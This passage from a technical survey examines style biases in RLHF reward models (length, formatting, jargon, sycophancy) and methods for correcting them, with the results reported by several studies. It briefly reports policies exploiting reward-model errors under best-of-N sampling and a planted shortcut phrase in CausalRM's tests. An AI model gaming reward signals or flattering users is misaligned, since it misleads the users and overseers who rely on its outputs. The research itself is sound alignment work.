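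Making an answer vaguer always changes its substance, because it removes detail. In the same set, the specific answer says that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while the vague one says that it helps with weight and supports health. A developer should label such a pair as differing in substance instead of calling it a tie. Hedging is similar, because "probably" changes what an answer claims.

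Some attributes don't apply to every response. When Reber and colleagues switched the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then switched it back, the result was a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". They therefore used only datasets where the attribute made sense for every example. Helpfulness, by contrast, can mean almost anything. Asking for a "more helpful" version produces different edits from asking for one with more relevant information, so the wording of the instruction defines the attribute.

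Correctness is easy to edit when it depends on a single fact, as in the bread answers. In a mathematical solution, changing one step makes the later steps inconsistent with it. Unless the rewriter changes those too, a reward model could detect the inconsistency without checking the mathematics.

A developer can confine warmth to an opening and closing sentence, which keeps the rest of the response the same but limits what the reward model learns from the pair. A model that learns to ignore "Great question!" may still reward warmth everywhere else.

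## What training on counterfactual pairs changes

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used counterfactual pairs to train reward models as well as to test them. After this training, four reward models disagreed with the human majority in 32.5% of comparisons, down from 39.4%. The average gap between the models' skew and people's skew fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0, and accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. On lists and sycophancy, however, the models moved further from people, which was likely given the design of the training pairs.

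### When the styled answer always loses

For each feature, the researchers searched Skywork's data for pairs in which neither response had it. GPT-4o then added the feature to the rejected response, while the chosen response and the label stayed the same. For example, a good plain answer might now be labeled better than a poor answer full of jargon. Each reward model trained on 500 to 1,000 pairs per feature, compared with 80,000 pairs in its original training. For lists and jargon, a quarter of the new training pairs were ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between chatbots' answers.

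The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements on vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would produce. Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Both rises could be chance, but they are in the expected direction, because training lowered the reward models' preferences for lists and sycophancy even though neither was excessive. The models had favored lists about as much as people did, and sycophancy slightly less.

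Like the pairs of plain correct and chatty wrong answers in the previous section, these pairs teach the reward model to penalize a feature rather than give it no weight. By Pukdee and colleagues' log-ratio rule, a feature that appears in every losing response and no winning one should get a score of minus infinity. The penalty stays finite only because training is short, so its size depends on the amount of training, not on what readers want. The ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena do little to offset it. Even if all 250 differed in list formatting, and the response with the list won 65.5% of them as in Skywork's data, responses with lists would still lose in 836 of the 1,000 training pairs.

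A penalty is useful when people dislike a feature more than the reward model does. The researchers also trained the models on length, jargon and vagueness together, using 500 pairs for each. The models' skew towards jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the human figure of 20.9%. Their skew towards length fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above the human figure of 33.7%. RewardBench accuracy dropped by about 0.9%.

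The design has another flaw, which the study's tests could not reveal. GPT-4o rewrote only losing responses, so a reward model could lower its loss by penalising GPT-4o's writing. In the test pairs, GPT-4o had rewritten both versions, so this penalty would cancel out. Training and testing also used the same rewriting instructions, so part of the improvement may apply only to GPT-4o's idea of jargon or vagueness. Adding the feature to the chosen response in half of the pairs would address both flaws, at least where the feature should not affect the reward.

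### One answer under two prompts

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, avoid rewriting responses. They keep the response fixed and change the prompt. Suppose the chosen answer to "How do I bleed a radiator?" has 150 words. Adding "Answer in 100 words or less" creates a prompt that this answer doesn't satisfy, so the reward model learns to score it higher under the original prompt. For the rejected answer, they add a limit that it does meet, and the model learns to score it higher with the limit than without. The added loss is:

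−log σ(r(prompt, chosen) − r(prompt + broken limit, chosen)) − λ log σ(r(prompt + met limit, rejected) − r(prompt, rejected))

The constant λ sets the relative weight of the two parts. These pairs can be labelled by counting words, so the labels don't depend on a labeller's taste and the text contains no traces of a rewriter.

Cai and colleagues first tried adding length limits to the prompts of ordinary pairs, which compare two responses. The reward models quickly learned to follow the limits but became worse at judging quality, so the researchers turned to comparing prompts. In an earlier test for length bias, they had trained six reward models on OpenAssistant, a public dataset of conversations, then replaced every prompt in the evaluation data with the words "empty prompt". Accuracy was 56% to 64% with the real prompts and 58% to 65% without them. Each model chose the same response with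 and without the real prompt in at least 88% of cases, so the models were evidently judging answers with little regard for the question.

To measure length bias, Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each evaluation pair twice, so that the better answer was longer in one version and shorter in the other. A rule that always picks the longer answer scores 50% on this test. Ordinary reward models scored 54% to 61%, and models trained with the added pairs scored 70% to 73%. ODIN, a method that trains separate outputs for quality and length, scored 56% to 68%.

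Both kinds of added pair were necessary. With either kind alone, accuracy on the balanced test was 50% to 59%, and the models followed length instructions less often than chance. A model trained only on broken limits gave a response a lower score whenever the prompt contained a limit, even one that the response met. This supports the criticism of pairs in which the styled answer always loses. The full design still has some of this problem, because the limit is always broken for chosen responses and always met for rejected ones. Giving every response one limit of each kind would be cleaner.

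It is unclear why these pairs reduce length bias. Both sides of each pair contain the same response, so its length cancels from the score difference, and the formula predicts no change in g. Cai and colleagues suggest that learning to follow length instructions teaches the model to represent length explicitly, so that it stops treating length as quality. Another possibility is that the pairs simply force the model to use the prompt. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

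The benefit carried over to policies. With DPO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the share of answers judged better than the starting model's was 42.5% after ordinary training and 64.3% with the added pairs, while average length fell from 248 to 205. With PPO and reward models based on Qwen2.5 7B, the share rose less, from 40.3% to 49.3%, and average length fell from 597 to 277. Unless many of the remaining comparisons were ties, the PPO policy trained with the added pairs was only about as good as its starting model.

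### Letting a reward model relabel the pairs

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) combined pairs that vary length with pairs that vary content. They selected 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was longer and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the responses. Some rewrites kept the content but changed the length, for example by adding filler or merging sentences. Others kept roughly the same length but changed the content, for example by removing details or replacing facts.

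A reference reward model labels the rewrites that keep the content. Suppose it scores a long answer A above a short answer B, and GPT-4o-mini then shortens A to about B's length. If the reference model now scores B higher, Kim and colleagues infer that A had scored higher because of its length, and they train on a pair that ranks B above the shortened A. They counted a pair as length-biased when more than half of its rewrites reversed the ranking in this way, which happened for 47.4% of pairs.

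This rule treats any preference between two answers of equal length as a preference about content. But a reward model may also score an answer higher for its format or tone, and GPT-4o-mini changed these too, for instance by turning prose into bullet points. Nobody checked the new labels against human judgement. Where the reference model originally agreed with the dataset, a reversal also overturns the dataset's label.

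When a rewrite changed an answer's content, the training pair always labels the original as better. That is reasonable if the rewrite deleted something or substituted something false, but GPT-4o-mini also elaborated on some answers. In one example, it added the names of hit songs to an answer about a musician's albums, which many readers would consider an improvement. An automatic filter was supposed to remove failed rewrites, but it kept more than 99% of the rewrites. It had been trained on those same rewrites, with the type of edit as the label, so it could recognise the type of edit without showing that the edit had worked.

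Kim and colleagues trained an existing reward model with 3 billion parameters on the resulting 412,286 pairs.

| Test | Before | After | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, much shorter answer won | 24.9% | 49.3% | 50% |
| RewardBench, chat | 71.8% | 49.1% | 50% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 48.5% | 51.0% | 50% |
| RewardBench, safety | 33.4% | 52.9% | 50% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 42.0% | 49.5% | 50% |
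| RewardBench 2, factuality | 36.4% | 46.1% | 25% |

The first five rows all move to about 50%, so a reward model that scored at random would appear to have improved in the same way. The factuality result shows that the trained model was not simply guessing. But it lost its ability to judge ordinary chat answers, even though its RewardBench average rose by two points. For RewardBench 2, Kim and colleagues report an average of 25.0% before training and 27.6% after. But the original model's five category scores average 29.3%, so performance fell slightly.

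Policies trained with the new reward models look better. After PPO with the original reward model, a policy had a length-corrected win rate of 19.0% against Llama 2 7B Chat. With two reward models trained on the counterfactual pairs, the rate was 36% to 37%, and the new policies also did better against stronger reference models. Uncorrected win rates rose less, from 28.5% to between 31% and 33%. That increase is within the noise, since three runs of the starting policy ranged from 21.7% to 31.6%. The new policies' answers were about half as long as before PPO, which may be a sign of overcorrection, as with Bu and colleagues' balanced data. Still, readers benefit if a policy can match the old win rate with half the text.

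### Editing quality and adding ties

Srivastava and colleagues trained on the edited pairs and off-topic ties of their method, Crome. From about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced roughly ten times as many edits, and filtering reduced the final dataset to about 3.5 times its original size. They compared Crome with training on the original pairs and with the method of swapping responses between prompts, which expands the data by a similar factor. These results are for Bradley–Terry reward models based on Gemma 2 9B, averaged over three training runs:

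| Test | Original pairs | Swapped responses | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 74.6% | 74.8% | 74.0% |
| RewardBench, average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| RewardBench, safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| reWordBench | 61.5% | 65.7% | 69.8% |

reWordBench applies changes such as paraphrasing, typos and extra quotation marks to RewardBench pairs, without changing which response is better. Crome had the highest accuracy, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. Accuracy drops by about 18 points between RewardBench and reWordBench for both of the other methods, and by about 16 for Crome. About half of its lead over swapping on altered text, and about three quarters of its lead over the original pairs, is therefore a lead it already had on unaltered text.

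Crome's two-point lead over swapping on RewardBench comes entirely from the safety category. Across the other three categories combined, swapping did slightly better. Edits that make an answer safer or less safe probably teach the model something it can't learn from borrowed responses. A different type of reward model, which reads both responses at once, benefited more from Crome and also improved in reasoning.

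Some of the benefit comes from the rewriter's ability to identify what makes an answer good. When the much smaller Gemma 3 27B wrote the edits, the pairwise reward model averaged 85.2% on RewardBench, compared with 87.8% using Gemini's edits and 82.5% using swapped responses. A team without a strong rewriter can expect about half as much improvement over swapping as Gemini's edits gave.

Adding ties also helped, with every version that included them scoring higher on average on each benchmark than edited pairs alone. Off-topic ties gave the best result on RewardBench, while ties between two relevant answers with similar substance gave the best result on reWordBench. This fits the argument that a reward model learns to ignore style in good answers only from ties between good answers.

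Srivastava and colleagues tested the reward models with best-of-N sampling rather than by training a policy. When each model chose from 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 45% of the time and the choice of the model trained on swapped responses 22% of the time. On harmful requests, however, choosing from more answers exploited errors in every reward model and made the outcome worse. As the number of candidates grew from two to 32, the share of requests that drew a harmful answer rose less under Crome (from 32.2% to 39.4%) than under the ordinary reward model (from 32.8% to 42.1%).

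### Rewrites that only measure sensitivity

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses rewrites to find the preference pairs from which a reward model is learning style, and reduces their influence without adding new pairs. A program writes several plainer versions of each chosen response by removing headings and bullets, cutting repetition or neutralising flattering phrases. Rules limit how much of the text can change and protect the numbers in mathematics and code.

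During training, the current reward model scores these versions. The sensitivity s of a pair is the average change in the chosen response's lead, plus a penalty for each plainer version that scores below the rejected response. The pair's weight in the loss is then:

weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

If a response leads by 1.2 points with its headings and by 0.5 without them, s is 0.7 and the pair gets a weight of 0.3. The program repeats this calculation throughout training.

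Liu and colleagues trained models on HelpSteer3, a later human-labelled dataset in the HelpSteer series, and tested them on RM-Bench. In RM-Bench's hard comparisons, the incorrect answer has the fancier style.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, ordinary training | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, ordinary training | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% |
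| Qwen3 8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% |

The rough calculation used earlier for RM-Bench separates the effects of correctness and style. For the 4B model, the weight on style falls from 1.35 to 1.16 and the weight on correctness rises from 1.00 to 1.16. This is an improvement, but the bias is still large because style counts for about as much as correctness.

When Liu and colleagues calculated the sensitivity scores only once, before training, overall accuracy on RM-Bench was 66.4%, below the 69.0% from ordinary training. An untrained reward model has not yet learned which styles to score highly, so the changes in its scores after rewrites identify the wrong pairs. This is a reason for caution about any method that filters data using a different model from the one being trained.

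The scoring rule also has the unwanted effect of penalising pairs in which the original chosen response was already losing, if the plainer version loses too. In some of these pairs, the better answer will be plain and the worse one elaborate, which makes them the best evidence against the shortcut. The program can't detect that the rejected response's style is responsible for the loss, because it rewrites only chosen responses.

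Liu and colleagues also tried training on the rewrites, with the plainer chosen response labelled as better than the original rejected one. The average score on three benchmarks fell from 74.9% to 74.4% with a small weight on these pairs and to 73.8% with a larger one. They conclude that rewrites work better for measurement than as extra training labels. That may hold for their simple edits, but the pairs included no ties or corrected facts, so the result isn't evidence against designs that include them.

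### Better pairs or more data?

The studies differ in how much data they added and how they built it. In the table, the results from Cai and colleagues are for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The other rows use the models discussed above, including the 4B model from Liu and colleagues.

| Study | What varies | What sets the label | Change in bias measure | RewardBench accuracy | Policy trained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
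| *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* | Style of the rejected response | Original label | Gap from human skew: 20.5 to 10.0 points | About unchanged | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Length or content, separately | Reference model, or original beats edit | Accuracy when the short answer won: 24.9% to 49.3% | 48.6% to 50.6% | Yes, PPO |
| Srivastava and colleagues | One quality at a time, plus ties | Direction of the edit | Accuracy on altered text: 61.5% to 69.8% | 79.1% to 85.5% | No, best-of-N only |
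| Liu and colleagues | Style of the chosen response | Original label, reweighted | Accuracy on hard pairs: 41.3% to 50.0% | 83.2% to 85.5% | No |
| Cai and colleagues | Length limit in the prompt | Whether the response meets it | Accuracy on length-balanced pairs: 55.6% to 72.4% | Not used | Yes, PPO and DPO |

The bias measures come from different tests, so their sizes aren't comparable. *One Bias After Another* sets the standard that extra words alone should not make a reward model prefer a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues and Cai and colleagues use the tests closest to this standard, and both tests include pairs in which the worse response has the favoured style.

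Only DynaCF uses the same training pairs as the baseline, although scoring the rewrites increases the resources needed for training by about 12%. Crome and the swapping method use similar amounts of data, so data volume doesn't bias a comparison between them, but it does affect comparisons with a model trained on the original pairs. Kim and colleagues compare a reward model trained on more than 400,000 additional pairs with one trained without them.

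Cai and colleagues roughly doubled their data but gave the baseline no extra data, so the added volume could explain their result. Testing each kind of pair alone partly addresses this problem. Adding one kind increased the data by about half but brought no consistent improvement, so volume alone is unlikely to explain the result for both kinds together.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* added only a thousand pairs, so the amount of extra data probably doesn't explain such large changes in skew. The models may have learned from the added feature or from GPT-4o's other changes. The researchers could test this by having GPT-4o rewrite the same number of rejected responses without adding the feature. If skew fell just as much, the models would not be learning from the pairs what the researchers intended.

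### When the edits lack variety

Researchers used counterfactual examples in text classification before they used them in reward models, and the examples did not always help. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2022) examined these failures. According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, they found that counterfactuals that don't target specific features can be ineffective because they are not diverse enough.

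The formula for preference pairs shows how this could happen with reward models. Suppose a rewriter creates every wrong answer by changing a number in the correct one. The two versions will either both include a safety warning or both omit it, so the pairs carry no information about how much to penalize a missing warning. The reward model may learn to check numbers but remain poor at noticing omissions, and collecting more edits of the same kind would not help.

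*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* targets known biases. Edits meant only to reduce a preference for jargon don't need to cover everything that makes an answer good. But they do need to cover the different forms of jargon, and a single rewriting instruction may not do that.

Adding editing rules for mathematics and code to DynaCF's general rules raised the 4B model's RM-Bench score from 71.5% to 73.1%. However, more than half of the gain came from the safety category, where responses were still edited under the general rules. Adding only the mathematics rules raised the safety score by 1.6 points, so some of these differences may be noise.

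Varied edits also can't replace ordinary preference pairs. Kim and colleagues used several editing methods for both length and content, but trained only on counterfactual pairs, and their reward model lost its ability to judge ordinary chat. Crome and the method from Cai and colleagues both mix the new pairs with the original data, so the reward model can still learn whatever the edits leave out. The unreliable labels in Kim and colleagues' data may have caused some of the damage, but keeping the original pairs is an easy precaution.

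The best check on the variety of the training edits is a test with changes they did not include. Crome's edits target qualities such as accuracy and completeness, while reWordBench uses changes such as typos and irrelevant code. The pairwise version of Crome did better than swapping on 21 of 23 such changes, so its training had evidently taught it more than how to recognise Gemini's edits. However, a policy is more likely to exploit other styles than typos and stray code.

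## Correcting for style statistically when the pairs cannot be redesigned

Developers can't always write new pairs. Votes on a public chatbot site come from conversations that have ended, and another company's reward model may come without its training data. Developers can still estimate how much style contributed to the votes or scores and subtract that amount.

Statistical correction requires a stronger assumption than a designed dataset does. If a rewriter pads an answer and keeps every fact, a change in preference must come from the padding. In existing votes, long and short answers also differ in many ways that nobody recorded. The estimated effect of length is right only if those differences are unrelated to length.

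### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry model

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, trace the usual correction to Chatbot Arena, which introduced it in 2024 as "style control". It adapted a length correction that AlpacaEval already used. Each chatbot has a strength β, and each style feature has a weight γ:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁ × difference in length + γ₂ × difference in bold text + …)

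The site then ranks chatbots by β alone. Suppose voters compare chatbots P and Q 400 times:

| Longer answer | Votes | Wins for P | Log-odds of a win for P |
|---|---|---|---|
| P's | 300 | 225 | 1.10 |
| Q's | 100 | 50 | 0 |

P wins 69% of all the votes, a lead of 0.79 points. If we code the length difference as +1 when P's answer is longer and −1 when Q's is, the two rows give β_P − β_Q + γ = 1.10 and β_P − β_Q − γ = 0, so P's lead and the weight on length are both 0.55. At equal length, P would win 63% of the time.

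The smaller lead is correct if voters like long answers for their length. But suppose they are indifferent to length, and the longer answer always contains one more useful step, worth 0.55 points. The vote counts would be the same, but P would deserve credit for including that step more often. Its average lead would be 0.55 + 0.55 × (0.75 − 0.25), or 0.82, which is close to the uncorrected figure. More votes of the same kind would not show which explanation is right.

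The method also needs overlap, meaning that each chatbot's answer is sometimes the longer one. If P's answer were longer in all 400 comparisons, we could estimate from the votes only the sum of P's lead and the weight on length. A site with many chatbots could estimate the weight from other chatbots' votes, but it would have to assume that length matters equally whichever chatbot wrote the answer.

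### What the correction does to rankings

Zilinskas and colleagues applied the correction to 137,113 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a chatbot comparison site run by the French government. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, after accounting for other formatting and for which models wrote the answers. On the slightly smaller set of votes with complete measurements, the figure was 20%, and it fell to 11% once the regression included length and language. Long answers tend to have more bold text and more lists, so the regression can estimate the combined effect of length and formatting more reliably than it can separate their individual effects.

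The full correction moved 36 models by at least ten places. Correcting for formatting alone dropped one Mistral model from 9th to 33rd and lifted GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. The change in a model's rating after this formatting correction correlated with its average formatting at r = −0.98. The method nearly guarantees this correlation, because it subtracts each feature's weight multiplied by how much the model uses that feature. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that their data cannot show whether the formatting was a bias or part of what made the answers good.

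They compared the rankings with benchmarks that don't depend on votes. Across 38 models, the uncorrected ranking had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The correlation was 0.70 after formatting control and 0.64 after the full correction. Formatting control lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks tested, though each drop could be due to chance. These results don't support the idea that corrected rankings measure ability better. They also don't rule out voter bias, since a capability benchmark doesn't test whether an answer is well presented.

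A single weight per feature can also correct too much for some prompts and too little for others. Across all votes, code blocks had almost no effect, but when Zilinskas and colleagues sorted prompts by task using rough keyword rules, code blocks raised the odds of winning by 13% in coding and lowered them by 6% in writing. Bold text raised the odds by 30% in conversations with one user message but by only 7% in longer ones.

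*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the same method on 1,571 votes by clinicians on 12 models. Ratings before and after the correction correlated at 0.96, and the paper concludes that style did not significantly affect the rankings. That conclusion is too strong, because models can change rank even when the ratings correlate highly. On MedArena, the top model fell to third and the second-ranked model rose to first. On Compar:IA, formatting control moved one model by 24 places, although ratings before and after correlated at 0.985.

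The clinicians' preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804. But length had a weight near zero once the regression included formatting and the models' strengths. The estimate was imprecise, so it doesn't show that clinicians were indifferent to length. Clinicians gave written reasons for 153 votes and cited depth and detail in about a third of them, and a correction for length can remove credit for those qualities.

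### Style control in tests of reward models

Style control can also reveal progress that biased test labels hide. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of StackExchange answers, ranked by users' votes. Larger models and more data improved results on tests with deliberately flawed answers, and the largest model also kept improving on questions with known answers. More training data did not improve results on tests based on opinion.

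Wang and colleagues suspected that the test labels favoured style more than their reward models did. They fitted the labels with a weighted sum of the differences in reward and style between the paired responses. This adjusts every reward model's predictions to fit the labels' preference for style as well as possible, so the remaining gap between two reward models reflects other qualities. With style controlled, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on Chatbot Arena votes, though still slightly worse on GPT-4's labels. The correction mattered more as models and training data grew, because the larger models relied less on style. It made little difference on the expert labels in *HelpSteer2*.

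The training data itself reduced the reward model's reliance on length. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs whose better answer was longer and 57% of pairs whose better answer was shorter. Accuracy on the longer group then stayed about the same, while accuracy on the shorter group rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pairs. More data can therefore weaken a shortcut when it contains enough counterexamples. Even with 15 million pairs, however, the models' choices correlated with length more strongly than the voters' choices did.

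### Subtracting the length trend from a reward

In 2024, ODIN built a similar separation into the reward model. The model has two outputs, one for quality and one for length, and only the quality output serves as the reward. Training also penalizes correlation between the quality output and length across a batch of mixed prompts. If better answers in the batch are longer because they contain more, the penalty discourages the model from rewarding the extra content.

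Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct a finished reward model without retraining it. They score a large batch of responses and calculate m, the average reward at each length, smoothed so that nearby lengths count most. They then subtract the part of a score difference that length alone would predict:

corrected difference = [r(A) − r(B)] − [m(length of A) − m(length of B)]

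Suppose answer A has 300 words and scores 4.2, and answer B has 100 words and scores 3.5. If answers of those lengths average 3.9 and 2.8, A is 0.3 points above the average for its length and B is 0.7 above, so B ranks higher after correcting for length.

The method assumes that answers of different lengths are equally good on average. When longer answers are better, it subtracts their real advantage too. Huang and colleagues suggest removing only part of the trend in such cases, so someone has to decide how much of the trend is bias.

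The correction raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.1 points across 33 reward models. Huang and colleagues also used the corrected scores to choose pairs for DPO, which improved the resulting policies. With Llama 3 8B and the reward model FsfairX, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 41.8% to 51.4%, and the average answer shortened from 2,404 characters to 1,867. A fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character reached 50.0%, so the smoothing added little in this test.

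A more basic problem is that m pools answers to different prompts, while best-of-N and policy training compare answers to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model gives 5 points to both a 400-word and a 500-word answer to a coding question, and 1 point to both a 50-word and a 150-word answer to a request for a birthday message. It has no length bias within either prompt, but a straight line fitted to the four scores rises by about one point per hundred words. Subtracting that trend puts the shorter answer to each prompt about one point ahead, which gives it a 74% chance of winning.

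*One Bias After Another* found this kind of mismatch in a best-of-64 test on AlpacaEval prompts. Across five reward models, Huang and colleagues' method reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04, but the average size within prompts rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

*One Bias After Another* proposes a correction inside the reward model. Before it gives a score, a reward model represents the response as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers average h over padded correct solutions to mathematics problems and over concise correct solutions to the same problems. The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, is a direction p that represents verbosity. They then remove the part of every response's representation that lies along p:

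h′ = h − (p·h)p

If the score is a weighted sum w·h, removing the verbosity direction p from h changes the score by −(p·h)(w·p). The first factor measures how verbose the response appears, and the second measures how strongly the reward model rewards verbosity. The second factor is negative if the model penalizes verbosity, so the method can also reduce a penalty on long answers.

Because both sets of solutions are correct and answer the same problems, correctness should not affect the direction. This makes the method closer to a counterfactual comparison than the other corrections here, although it applies the same direction to every prompt. It still depends on the padding adding nothing useful. A single direction may also miss part of the bias. In the smallest Skywork model, a classifier could still distinguish long from short solutions fairly well after the direction was removed.

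In a best-of-64 test on mathematics problems, the removal reduced the average absolute within-problem correlation between reward and length from 0.076 to 0.007. Average accuracy across the five models rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the entire gain came from the older DeBERTa model, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four changed by at most 0.2 points, so removing their small remaining length bias did not help them select correct answers.

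Open-ended prompts had no known answers, so the researchers compared the two longest and two shortest of 64 responses to each prompt. The longest responses may also have been the most complete, so the direction may include completeness. Average within-prompt correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04. In length-corrected comparisons, the new selections beat the original reward models' selections between 51% and 54% of the time for four models, but only 46% of the time for AllenAI's.

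The same approach failed on agreement with users. The researchers removed a direction that separated agreeing with a user's suggested answer from disagreeing. Before the removal, when AllenAI's model would have chosen a wrong answer by itself, a correct suggestion led it to the right one 70% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. Afterward, a correct suggestion worked only 20% to 37% of the time. On one of the four datasets, the model also accepted wrong suggestions more often than before. Useful and harmful agreement evidently share much of the same direction, so removing it to reduce harmful agreement also reduces useful agreement.

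### Resetting individual units

CIRM, the method in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, changes individual neurons instead. It measures how strongly each neuron's activity correlates with five features: length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. It then fixes the most strongly correlated neurons at their median values, whatever the prompt or response. This changed 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a small reward model, and fewer than 0.1% in FsfairX. If a neuron's activity reflects both length and completeness, fixing it removes both signals.

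The study tested CIRM, Huang and colleagues' method, and the fixed length penalty on RM-Bench. The style weights below come from the same rough calculation as before. A weight of zero means no preference for detailed or formatted answers.

| Correction | FsfairX, easy | FsfairX, hard | Style weight | GRM, easy | GRM, hard | Style weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 1.02 | 86.7% | 45.7% | 1.02 |
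| Fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 0.58 | 84.0% | 51.3% | 0.80 |
| Length trend removed | 59.6% | 80.1% | −0.50 | 69.5% | 67.0% | 0.06 |
| CIRM | 89.0% | 49.0% | 1.06 | 86.2% | 47.6% | 0.96 |

Removing the length trend made GRM almost neutral but made FsfairX penalise style, although both models started with the same style weight. Developers therefore need to test the correction separately on each reward model. On this benchmark, CIRM avoided the usual trade-off between easy and hard comparisons, as claimed, but it did so by barely changing the bias.

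CIRM did help in some DPO experiments. When GRM was used to choose the training pairs for Llama 3 8B, CIRM raised the length-corrected win rate from 37.5% to 41.9% and the uncorrected rate from 47.5% to 50.1%. Average answer length rose only from 2,193 to 2,201 characters, so shorter answers can't explain the gain.

### Choosing a correction for each dataset

BiasReducer, from Liu and colleagues, learns a separate correction for each of several attributes, such as length, confidence and flattery. It uses measured differences between responses and controlled rewrites to find how the reward model represents each attribute. It then edits only w, the weights that turn the representation into a score. For a direction C and a strength λ, the edited weights are:

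w′ = w − λ[(w·C)/(C·C)]C

When λ is 1, this is the same as removing a direction from h. BiasReducer differs in how it finds the direction and sets the strength. It chooses the λ that changes scores most without reducing accuracy on labelled data by more than a fixed amount. For a new dataset, it selects the attributes that are most strongly related to the scores and that change the scores most when edited. This step requires no labels, and using 100 examples gave the same selection as using the full dataset in 89% of trials.

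The selection can go wrong when the quality of an answer affects its style. If complete answers are longer and a good reward model scores them higher, length will be strongly related to the scores, and BiasReducer may remove it. The limit on lost accuracy gives some protection, but only to the extent that the original data's labels are free of the same bias. The selected edits then apply to every prompt in the dataset, including prompts that ask for detail.

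Liu and colleagues trained two policies, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from RM-Mistral-7B, with and without the edits. Qwen3 4B's answers averaged 274 words before training, 331 after training on the original scores and 285 after training on the edited ones. Claude Sonnet 5 rated their quality at 4.24, 4.29 and 4.53 out of 10, respectively. For Llama 3.2 3B, the edited scores led to shorter answers of about the same quality. These tests measured only verbosity and flattery, so they don't rule out that the policies shifted to another bias.

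### Letting the model separate substance from style

All the corrections so far require a list of features. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, which retrains the reward model and is meant to work without such a list. It splits the representation into two parts and calculates the reward from only one. A second output is trained to predict the label from the other part, while the representation is trained to make that prediction fail. Other loss terms limit how much information the parts can carry and require that the two together can reconstruct the original representation.

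CausalRM's training cannot guarantee that the "causal" and "non-causal" parts match their names. If length predicts the labels, the model can lower its loss by using length in the reward. Pushing predictive information out of the non-causal part does not prevent this, and may encourage it. The limit on information should favour a compact signal, but a stylistic shortcut can be more compact than a judgement of correctness. When quality causes style, the training does not push CausalRM to remove useful substance, but no label distinguishes that substance from a bias shared by all the labellers.

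CausalRM was nevertheless less affected by a planted shortcut. Yang and colleagues put a stock opening phrase before 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones, then tested on data where the phrase was equally common in both. The shortcut lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy on dialogue by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7. In mathematics, policies trained with PPO reached 74.0% accuracy with CausalRM and 67.8% with an ordinary reward model.

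The evidence on length is less convincing. CausalRM's average reward was nearly constant across solutions of different lengths, but the comparison pools problems of different difficulty. A reward model could show no overall trend and still favour longer or shorter solutions to the same problem.

### Correction or new pairs?

| Approach | What the developer needs | Where the correction applies | When useful content makes answers longer |
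|---|---|---|---|
| Style regression | Votes and feature counts | One weight per feature for all prompts | Removes credit for some of the content |
| ODIN | Labels and retraining | Correlation across mixed prompts | Discourages rewarding the content |
| Huang and colleagues | A batch of scored responses | One length curve for all prompts | Subtracts the content's average value |
| Removing a direction | Contrasting responses | One direction for all prompts | Spares the content if both sides of the contrast share it |
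| CIRM | About 500 labelled pairs | Same neurons and values for all prompts | Loses any content those neurons represent |
| BiasReducer | Labelled pairs, rewrites and new responses | One set of edits per dataset | May select length for removal |
| CausalRM | Labels and retraining | A learned split for all prompts | Can keep both the content and the bias |
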